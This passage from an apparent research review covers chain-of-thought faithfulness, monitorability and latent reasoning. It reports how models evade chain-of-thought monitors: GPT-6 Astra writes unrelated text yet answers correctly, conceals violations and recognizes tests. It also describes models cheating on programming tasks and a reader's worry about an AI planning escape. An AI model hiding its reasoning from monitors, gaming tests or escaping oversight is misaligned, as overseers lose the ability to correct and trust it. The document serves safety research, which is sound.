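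Across five sets of traces, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.749 with one language model's activations and 0.737 with another's. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 0.5. The best alternative method scored 0.655 and 0.644. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged 0.575 and 0.502.

VERITAS may be a useful detector, but it detects properties of the text as they appear in another model's activations, not the computation that produced the answer. Wang and colleagues fed finished traces to Llama 3.1 8B and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 and recorded the activations as these models processed them. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of the traces, so the recorded activations cannot contain the computation that led to those answers. The labels don't come from inside a language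 model either. In BonaFide they depend on whether the text acknowledges the hint, and in the other four datasets they depend on the judgment of expert annotators.

In a control for their study of security flaws, Li, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B reread its own analyses and trained probes on its activations to tell whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as tracing how data flows through a program. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. But classifiers given only the words did about as well, and the probes' advantage over them was no greater on DeepSeek-14B's own analyses than on a larger system's. So the probes may have detected only what was written in the text. The evidence that the content affected the answer came from the intervention described earlier, and that evidence was modest.

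### Tables, checklists and program states

Nearly all of these tests use ordinary prose or step-by-step calculations, and few use written situation models. In the closest study, *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to fill in a structure before giving an answer. One task used a grading rubric that marks each point in a student's chemistry answer as true or false. Another used a list of the values that a program's variables take as the program runs. Each of these structures describes one state of affairs, and a fixed rule determines the answer from it. The other tasks used a fact-checking list and a query to a table.

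Because the rule is fixed, the researchers could edit an entry and know exactly how the answer should change. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1. For the input 3, the list should read "doubled: 6", and the output is 7. If someone changes the 6 to an 8, a language model that works from the list will answer 9, while one that works from the program will still answer 7. The table shows how often answers agreed with the structure before and after such edits.

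| | Rubric, before | Rubric, after | Program states, before | Program states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 60% | 47% |

The larger Qwen models followed an edited rubric as reliably as their own. When the task was to list program states, larger models gave answers that matched their own lists more often than smaller models did, but matched edited lists less often. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models work out the output directly from the program. A reader who saw only the unedited lists would have concluded that the models got their answers from those lists.

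Ignoring the edit may not be a fault, since 7 is the program's true output and the standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might change the list. But telling Qwen3 8B to treat the list as the highest authority made no difference on this task. Training on examples of following edits helped more with the rubrics, where the share of answers that agreed both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%.

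The problem nearly disappeared when the language model only had to copy its structure correctly to an outside program, which calculated the answer. The answer then necessarily depends on the written situation model, as in the tug-of-war program. Lanham and colleagues caution that a language model could still choose an answer first and write a program to fit it.

Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so their results don't cover long traces. Nobody seems to have compared derivations and situation models using the same tests on the same problems. The evidence so far suggests that the form of the trace matters less than whether the language model can get the answer without using what it wrote.

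### When the language model needs the text

A written trace can often be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't fully explain the reasoning. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that this depends on whether the model needs the trace to do the task. A trace may rationalize an answer the model has already computed, in which case it can leave out anything. But if the task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to do part of the computation in the trace, where a monitor can read it. Korbak and colleagues draw the same distinction, based on the limited number of steps that fit inside one pass.

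The argument fits several results above. Models can easily follow hints without written reasoning, and traces leave out the most in those cases. Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on written reasoning was heaviest for algebra problems. Emmons and colleagues also tested tasks that required written reasoning, and Bürger and colleagues describe monitoring on those tasks as perfect or nearly perfect.

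Bürger and colleagues nevertheless found failures on tasks of this kind. In one task, Qwen3-8B sorted patients into ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts such as age, sex, medication and laboratory values. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without a trace, so it could not have been justifying an answer it already had. Then they removed one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 traces with and without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either fact in the reasoning it wrote in the traces.

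A language model may need to write out some of its reasoning to reach a diagnosis, but not the part a monitor cares about. For example, it might need to write out unit conversions and then take the patient's sex into account internally at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues let the model reason without the fact and inserted it only when the model had settled on an answer. Inserting it that late produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the query. Most of the influence therefore passed through the written reasoning, apparently by slightly changing many steps that were about something else. They expect monitoring to work when a behavior takes many consecutive steps devoted to it, such as planning a complicated deception, but they have not tested this.

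The experiment tested language models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the influences were harmless. A doctor, for example, would want a diagnosis to take sex into account. The scoring would also give full marks to a trace that listed every fact as an influence. Even so, the experiment narrows the argument from necessity. A hard task forces some of the computation into the text, but a bias can affect that computation without being a separate step in it.

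### Measuring and training monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues, leaves faithfulness aside and measures what a monitor can predict. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of its evaluations, describes the three types. In an intervention evaluation, the monitor has to recognize that something added to the prompt influenced the response. In a process evaluation, it looks for steps needed to solve a task, such as the theorems used in a physics problem. In an outcome evaluation, it predicts a property of the final response without seeing that response. The score for outcomes is

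√(sensitivity × specificity),

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that raises the alarm every time has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

Guan and colleagues found most leading systems fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors given the chain of thought outperformed those given only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably make traces less monitorable. They also found that a developer could replace a large language model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but would use more compute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes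 a substitute measure that is easier to run, in which a language model grades whether a trace is legible and whether it covers the reasoning needed for the answer.

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, went a step further and trained for this property. Their method samples several traces and answers for the same question, and rewards a trace that makes its own answer more predictable than the other traces do. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

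log P(answer | question, its own trace) − log [average of P(answer | question, trace) over the sampled traces].

Training uses no monitor, so the language model is not trained to fool one. A further constraint limits how much the answers that follow a given trace can change, which discourages the model from giving words a private meaning.

The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which lowered its monitorability on science questions from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4, as graded by a language model. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. They also trained a small language model that had cheated on 86.3% of programming tasks, with traces that gave a monitor almost no sign of it. Afterward, it cheated on 26.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

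Much of the benefit in that experiment came from less cheating, and the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. The reward also differs from what a monitor needs, because a trace can make its answer predictable simply by stating it. For example, "The pump is off, so I will answer that it is off" predicts the answer perfectly but doesn't show that the answer came from the supervisor's note. However, Anwar and colleagues report that their training increased the share of consequential reasoning, so the language models weren't only stating their answers.

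### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

Li, Ma and colleagues argue that evidence for one of these properties does not by itself establish the other, and that anyone who infers one from the other has to test the connection directly. In the first of their two case studies, on security flaws, monitoring failed although there was some evidence that the reasoning content affected the answers. The jury scored 42% against a baseline of 53%, and it did no better than the baseline on two other systems' analyses. Across all three systems, it labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and tended to label the others partially correct. Under stricter instructions that required quoted evidence from the code, almost nothing passed.

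A second human expert received the same material as the jury: the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer. The two humans agreed moderately, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. The material evidently contained information that the jury didn't use, so the jury's failure doesn't show whether the traces were faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues accept that newer systems would probably make better jurors.

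In the second study, monitoring succeeded, but whether the traces were faithful remained unknown. The study tested DeepSeek-14B on 398 exam questions, with and without a claim that some authority supported a wrong answer. In one history question, the model correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to pilgrimages, but it switched to trade routes when told that a Stanford professor preferred that answer. With the claim included, the model gave the wrong answer attributed to the authority on 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the claim. The monitor scored perfectly on a balanced test of 22 cases, but so did a rule that ignored the trace.

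The researchers then looked for where in DeepSeek-14B the hint took effect. They copied activations from runs without the hint into runs with it, to see whether this restored the right answer. In seven such tests, they found no site where copying reliably restored the changed answers more than it affected the controls. Although 73% of the traces they examined mentioned the authority, they could not establish that the mention reflected how the hint worked.

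They propose that anyone who makes a claim about a trace should list each link between computation, trace, answer and monitor, and say whether it was tested or assumed. Their example is a university that wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by an authority in cases like those tested, but it could not present the trace to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

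## Reasoning that is never written down

Every language model does some computation that never appears in its chain of thought, and monitors that read the chain of thought miss it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) calls it lucky that language models reason in readable text, and lists a shift toward latent reasoning as one of four threats to this.

### How to compute more without text

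A language model can do more reasoning without writing it down if it does more in each forward pass, takes its own vectors as input instead of words, or runs its layers several times for each token.

An ordinary transformer might solve the pump problem in a single pass, with one layer working out that the valve is closed and a later layer working out that the pump is off. The number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another, but training can teach a language model to do more steps in parallel or to need fewer of them. A newer system may therefore answer immediately where an older one had to write out its reasoning.

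Coconut, a method for training latent reasoning, changes what happens between passes. Normally a language model uses its last-layer vector to pick a word, and starts the next pass from the vector stored for that word. With Coconut it skips the choice:

- ordinary step: next input = stored vector of the chosen word
- Coconut step: next input = last-layer vector

Researchers call these vectors continuous thoughts or latent tokens. In most of the experiments below, the language model takes six latent steps, then switches back to words and answers. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes how it learns to do this. The model first learns from written solutions, and then training replaces one written step at a time with a vector until no written steps remain. In a related method, CODI, the model also learns to write out solutions. Training then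 makes its activations just before it answers from latent steps more similar to its activations after it writes the steps out.

Looped language models, also said to have recurrent depth, send each token through the same layers more than once. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the effective depth as

effective depth = L × T,

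where L is the number of layers and T the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B, a small looped system from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Other designs loop only some of the layers. Suppose that "the valve is closed" emerges only in the last layer. An ordinary transformer would have to write it down before its early layers could use it, but in a looped one the first layer receives it at the start of the next loop.

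Supporters expect both designs to save computation. A written chain of thought takes one pass per token, and six latent tokens can replace dozens of written ones. Looping adds depth without adding weights to store. Supporters also expect the designs to make models more capable. Writing a word commits a language model to one option, while a vector can in principle carry several at once, so Coconut might explore many branches of a problem in parallel. Theorists have shown that latent reasoning of this kind could solve some search problems more effectively than written reasoning.

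The gains so far are smaller than the theory allows. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used four methods to train Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. ProsQA is a set of logic problems about which category something belongs to. The token counts include latent tokens.

| | Arithmetic problems | Tokens | ProsQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 30.1% | 4.2 | 87.8% | 8.6 |
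| Written reasoning | 59.4% | 29.7 | 95.2% | 42.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 10.2 | 97.6% | 14.7 |
| CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 99.0% | 17.7 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent tokens contributed little to the apparent advantage of latent reasoning on ProsQA. When they cut the latent steps short, the systems almost always gave the same answer, even with no latent tokens at all. They then trained systems that could answer immediately, after latent reasoning or after written reasoning, having learned all three modes from the same data. Immediate answers now did as well as Coconut and came within 0.4 percentage points of CODI, so the earlier advantage probably came from training on worked solutions. On arithmetic the latent tokens did matter, but written reasoning scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher. These results don't rule out larger gains from latent reasoning in larger systems.

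### How long a task can go unwritten

The evidence for large systems comes mostly from tests in which a language model has to answer at once. In June 2026 a paper called *Think Fast* proposed summing up such tests in a single number, the time horizon without a chain of thought. The researchers collect tasks that people need different amounts of time to do, make the language model answer immediately, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

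P(success) = σ(a · ln(t / h)).

Here t is the time a person needs, a is a negative number that sets how quickly success falls as t increases, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Think Fast* put h at 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. It forecast that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The same researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, with anything from eight minutes to an hour possible. The UK government's AI Security Institute used only mathematics problems and got 30.9 minutes for Astra, against 3.6 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute warned that its figure for Astra may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems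 in training.

The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes is uncertain and depends heavily on tasks that nobody ran. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, and fitting a curve requires failures as well as successes. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. To constrain the estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets, with tasks of between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate dropped to 18.7 minutes. With three imaginary sets, of 4, 8 and 16 hours, it was 43 minutes. Leaving out the sets on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave 9.2 minutes. Assuming failure on the imaginary sets is reasonable, since Astra already fails many shorter puzzles.

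The curve is also shallow. With h at 18.7 minutes, the curve predicts a success rate of about 22% on tasks that take people three hours, and reaches 80% only on tasks that take them a minute and a half or less. Human time also doesn't measure the number of steps in a task. People are slow at sums that a network may do in a few layers, so a horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean that Astra can do 30 minutes' worth of planning in its activations.

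The scores on individual tasks are easier to interpret:

| Immediate answers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne stories (who believes what) | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

Following a chain of up to ten look-ups resembles a derivation, because each step needs the previous result. Keeping track of who believes what seems to require a situation model. Astra is now nearly perfect at both tasks, so the scores don't favor either account of how it reasons internally. When the researchers added meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 500, to each prompt, its score on competition mathematics rose by another 12 points.

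Readers of the estimate disagreed about what it means for safety. One replied that even four minutes of planning is enough for a person to wonder how to escape, and that a language model on a long task can repeat such episodes any number of times. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for ambitious long-term plans if companies monitor competently. The limited depth of a pass in an ordinary transformer weakens the first reader's worry, because many short episodes can form one long chain of reasoning only if their results go through something the model writes. That could be the chain of thought, but it could also be a command to another program.

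### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a system card that reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

The decrease appeared in ordinary tests, in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI used Guan and colleagues' evaluations, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, Astra's gave the monitor less information than Sol's at most lengths, but the gap mostly closed once the chains were long enough. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which leave out the evidence a monitor needs.

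In two kinds of test it did not. One adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them, as in the example of the supervisor's note. Astra's final answers did mention the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, though. Monitors that saw only actions and answers generally did better with Astra, but in one test this was because Astra concealed a violation less skillfully.

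OpenAI also found that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave it nowhere else to write its reasoning. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In chains of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told each system to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug and still gave the right answer, which can't have come from that text in any ordinary sense.

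The UK AI Security Institute added that Astra's chain of thought is generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases. It concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeds.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that these findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed Astra to evade monitors. This is true of the evasion results, in which Astra sometimes succeeded, but ordinary monitorability dropped without any such instruction. A stronger qualification is that OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The company gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing, and told it to solve them secretly while doing other work. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. This result fits the argument from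 necessity, but the argument covers fewer tasks as Astra becomes able to do more without writing.

OpenAI also says that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol, and regards this as the main protection. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw low rates of misbehavior in its tests but thinks they are little evidence of how Astra is aligned. It cites the three-day testing period and the 41.1% of samples at one high setting in which Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

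### Whether the architecture is to blame

Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of Astra. *The Information* had reported this first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticized the original report as alarmist. They said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming the design. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, whose review runs to mid-October, still write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

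Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how several OpenAI systems came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Other experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

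Pachocki replied that monitoring may become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI likewise says in the system card that it is quite confident architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew during reinforcement learning and is correlated with how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

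Experiments on small looped systems lend Pachocki some support. Wang and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B problems along with a user's guess at the answer, told it not to reveal that it had used the guess, and measured how often a monitor could tell. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight, the monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. It hardly changed on the other five tasks. Looped systems were also no less monitorable overall than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. Extra loops can therefore reduce monitorability, but a looped design doesn't by itself make a language model opaque. Ouro is far smaller than Astra, and eight loops is twice its normal setting, so we can't tell from this experiment what happened at OpenAI.

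The cause may matter less than the trend to someone who depends on monitoring. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical response to the release, points to Pachocki's (2026) admission in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". The response presents this as alarming because, in its view, such monitoring is OpenAI's primary bet. If Pachocki is right that architecture isn't the cause, a promise not to use looped layers would not stop the decline.

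Other developers report something similar. Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", as quoted by Davies and Bearman, but describes its chain of thought as legible, informative and free of spontaneous attempts to obscure the reasoning. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful systems, the Mythos class. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to its system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model was better in some tests at getting past monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognizing evaluations.

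These statements are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tests. Davies and Bearman want developers to report the same five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture
- how legible the text is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behavior gets past the monitor
- how much the text adds to monitoring actions alone

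They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each leave some of these out, although at least one developer has reported every item. They hope that with disclosure, letting monitorability decline would damage a company's reputation. They acknowledge that the Astra case is a mixed precedent. OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew a good deal of criticism, and released the system anyway. OpenAI says it will not accept further declines beyond some limit without new ways to show that its systems are aligned, but the system card doesn't give a number for that limit.

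### Reading latent tokens

If part of the reasoning moves into vectors, a monitor might try to read them. The simplest tool, vocabulary projection, treats a latent token as if the language model were about to turn it into a word. It compares the token's vector with the output vector for every word in the vocabulary and lists the best matches.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's April 2026 study gives the example of finding the total time Carmen spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if each crossword takes her 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. The written steps would be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a version of GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the best-matching words at three successive points were 30, 40 and 70.

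To check thousands of problems, the researchers wrote a program that starts at the answer and works backward, looking for the numbers of a correct solution among the ten best matches at earlier positions. When the answer was correct, the program found a complete correct solution 93% of the time for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and 65% to 71% of the time for the other three systems. In these searches, the program could also take numbers from the question itself. Without those numbers, the rate fell to 65% for the Coconut version and 8% to 17% for the others. When the answer was wrong, the program found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of cases. It found solutions borrowed from other problems at most 8% of the time, so it wasn't finding every solution it searched for.

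A monitor usually won't have a correct solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the steps without one. Their program takes the best-matching number at each position and proposes a calculation that would produce it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded number changes as that calculation predicts. For instance, if the crossword time became 11 minutes, 30 should become 33. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, every step passed all three such tests in 67% of correct answers, and at least one of the three in 93%. The method worked much less well on wrong answers, which are the most important ones for a monitor to understand.

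In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (June 2026), Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues asked whether patterns like these are related to latent reasoning. They trained a control on the same schedule as Coconut, but gave it the same fixed tokens for every problem instead of feeding vectors back. On a task about finding routes through a graph, earlier researchers had seen Coconut's probabilities spread over several possible nodes and then settle on those leading to the target, and had taken this as evidence of a search through many routes at once. The control showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results appeared in the control more often than in CODI.

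Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent tokens. Coconut's accuracy on the graph task fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so it didn't need the supposed search. On arithmetic, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. They conclude that latent tokens are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and that only controls and interventions can show how a system uses them.

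The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The recovered solutions in the April study all come from arithmetic, where both studies found that latent tokens matter, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their evidence is correlational. The June control shows that readable intermediate results don't depend on feeding vectors back, but the model may still use those results, because fixed tokens also provide extra positions at which to compute, as dots do. A reader who finds 30 and 40 in the vectors has probably learned something about the calculation, but can't conclude that the answer came from adding them.

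*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) provides the missing intervention for a simple case. Liang and Pan used CODI to train a small transformer to multiply a running value by each new number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. From 7, 3 and 4 it should get 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39. The intermediate value, here 22, could be read from the latent tokens. Swapping in activations from a problem with a different intermediate value changed the answer, mostly when the swap came early in the latent steps.

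On problems with four or more steps, however, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. The divisor also mattered. With a divisor of 50, multiplication can give different values the same remainder. For example, 7 × 10 and 12 × 10 both leave 20, so the system can lose the distinction between 7 and 12. With a prime divisor, multiplying by anything other than zero never gives two different values the same remainder. In that case, the readable steps largely disappeared and accuracy dropped.

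Latent reasoning is also less sequential than written reasoning. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed one step at a time and measured the effect on later steps. Each written step mainly affected the next one, while the effect of a latent step often skipped steps. In Coconut, it frequently went straight from an early step to the last.

The reasoning that researchers recover looks more like a derivation with much of it missing than a situation model. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 are intermediate conclusions of a calculation, but the vectors rarely contain the operations that connect them, so a reader or program has to guess the rule behind each step. In Liang and Pan's longer problems, only the latest value survives, which is closer to a record of the current state than to an argument for it. The pattern in the graph task would have been the best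 candidate for several situation models held at once, but the June study undermined it more than any other pattern. Each of these tasks has a single correct sequence of intermediate values, so they reveal little about what latent reasoning would look like on an open question.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which tested systems with up to 8 billion parameters. They describe latent vectors as compressed, faithful records of reasoning steps, but "faithful" is too strong a word because so few answers depended on the vectors. A linear formula could predict a written step's activations from the matching latent tokens, and small, targeted edits to an early vector changed more than a fifth of the answers. However, removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7%. Replacing them with those from another problem changed 2.5%,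 compared with 95% for replacing a written chain of thought.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can apply vocabulary projection to ordinary activations too, and unlike a probe, it doesn't need a list of facts to look for. But it produces only a list of single words, and it suits vectors that resemble those a language model uses to write. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that it worked for them partly because Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions. A system that developed latent reasoning during its original training might use vectors that don't match any particular words.

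The Jacobian lens, which the VERITAS detector uses, looks further ahead in the text, so it may pick up a concept that the language model is using but isn't about to write. Researchers have begun to apply it to latent tokens, but a fluent description of a vector can mislead a reader in the same way as a fluent chain of thought. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which the lens's output suggested that a language model was following a certain strategy, but interventions on the same activations did not support this.

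Developers are using such tools despite these problems. OpenAI lists activation-based monitors among the alternatives it is investigating after Astra. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult. Translating activations into text was going better, and monitors that Anthropic already runs on its products build on these tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

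## What each kind of check costs and what it misses

The pump problem is small enough for any method to work, but as it grows, a full truth table soon takes much more work than a derivation. Suppose there is a chain of n statements, each of which implies the next. If the pump is on, the valve is open; if the valve is open, the tank fills; and so on. The last statement is false, so the operator concludes that the pump is off. Deriving this takes n − 1 uses of modus tollens, while a full truth table has 2ⁿ rows.

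| Facts | Steps in the derivation | Rows in the full table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 19 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 29 | 1,073,741,824 |

A reader who checked one row per second would need 34 years for the last table.

Suppose that the last of the 30 facts is true and the operator concludes that the pump is on. No derivation exists, but a single row refutes the argument: the pump is off and the other 29 facts are true. The reader goes through the 30 premises once and finds that they are all true and the conclusion is false. Exactly 30 rows satisfy these premises, and the pump is off in 29 of them. In the remaining row, everything is on and the conclusion is true, but this doesn't show whether the argument is valid.

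Reasoning with situation models takes less work than the table suggests, because nobody has to write out every row. One can start from the last fact and rule out every row in which the fact before it is true, then do the same for the fact before that, and so on. After 29 rounds, one row is left. This takes about as much work as the derivation, and each round relies on the same inference.

A chain is also an unusually easy case for derivations. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of reasoning tests that includes harder cases. In one family of problems, tasks form a pyramid. Each task depends on the two below it and can be done in either of two ways, and the goal is to prove that the top task can be done. A pyramid of height 10 has 66 tasks, 11 of them in the bottom row. Going through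 every combination of ways to do the bottom row alone takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 cases. Working upward and proving once that each task can be done takes only 55 intermediate results, with four cases each.

For other problems, the length of the shortest proof depends on which rules are allowed. Suppose some rooms are joined by corridors, some of the corridors are lit, and there is one statement per room about whether the number of lit corridors meeting there is odd or even. Every lit corridor has two ends, so the total over all rooms is even, and any set of statements that makes it odd is contradictory. This counting argument proves the contradiction in one sentence. Resolution, a method common in automated provers, has a single rule, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". It has no way to count, and on well-connected networks its shortest proofs of the contradiction grow exponentially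 with the size of the network.

Nobody knows whether some other set of rules gives every valid propositional argument a short proof, meaning one whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the argument. This is the question of whether NP equals coNP. An invalid propositional argument always has a short refutation, because a countermodel needs only one truth value per fact, but finding that countermodel can take a long search.

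### Formal statements that don't match the text

A proof assistant can only check the formal statement that someone gives it. When a language model reasons in ordinary language, a second one usually translates its steps into logic, and a mistake there can make a wrong step look right. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give an example that starts from 3ˣ = 5. The original step correctly arrived at 45, and the researchers changed this to 51. Kimina, a small language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned the wrong step into a true theorem. A simplified version would look like this:

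```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

The error is "x : ℕ", which makes x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and any conclusion can be proved from it. If x is a real number, about 1.46, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45 and the theorem is false. Kimina had given x the right type when the step ended in 45.

Asking for a value of x that makes the premise true would have exposed this mistranslation. Before trusting a proof, it is generally worth looking for a situation model of its premises. But this test would miss other errors. Suppose a translator reverses both conditionals in the pump fallacy, so that they read "if the tank is filling, the valve is open" and "if the valve is open, the pump is on". The premises can all be true together, so they pass the test. "The pump is on" now follows from "the tank is filling", and Lean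 accepts the proof even though it proves a different argument from the original.

The checklist for translations in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes reversed conditionals, a misplaced "not", and swapping who did something with whom it was done to. For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts examined 100 translated statements and found some that kept only one direction of an "if and only if". Smaller slips can also make a valid argument fail, because a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated predicates, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes trouble with expressions that are valid in C but contradictory as mathematics, as "x = x + 1" would be. A bad translation can therefore hide a flawed step or cause a sound one to be flagged.

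Cornish and colleagues tested how often translators repair errors. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model write a false version of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean. Another language model then tried to prove each formal statement and to disprove it with a countermodel. If Lean accepts a proof of a statement translated from a false step, the translator has silently corrected the error.

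All four small models trained specially for translation often silently corrected errors. Goedel, one of the four, was the best at translating correct steps but also silently corrected the most errors on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training rewards translators for statements that turn out to be provable. General-purpose systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected far fewer errors. However, the test catches only some mistranslations. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score, even though its output would keep none of the original content.

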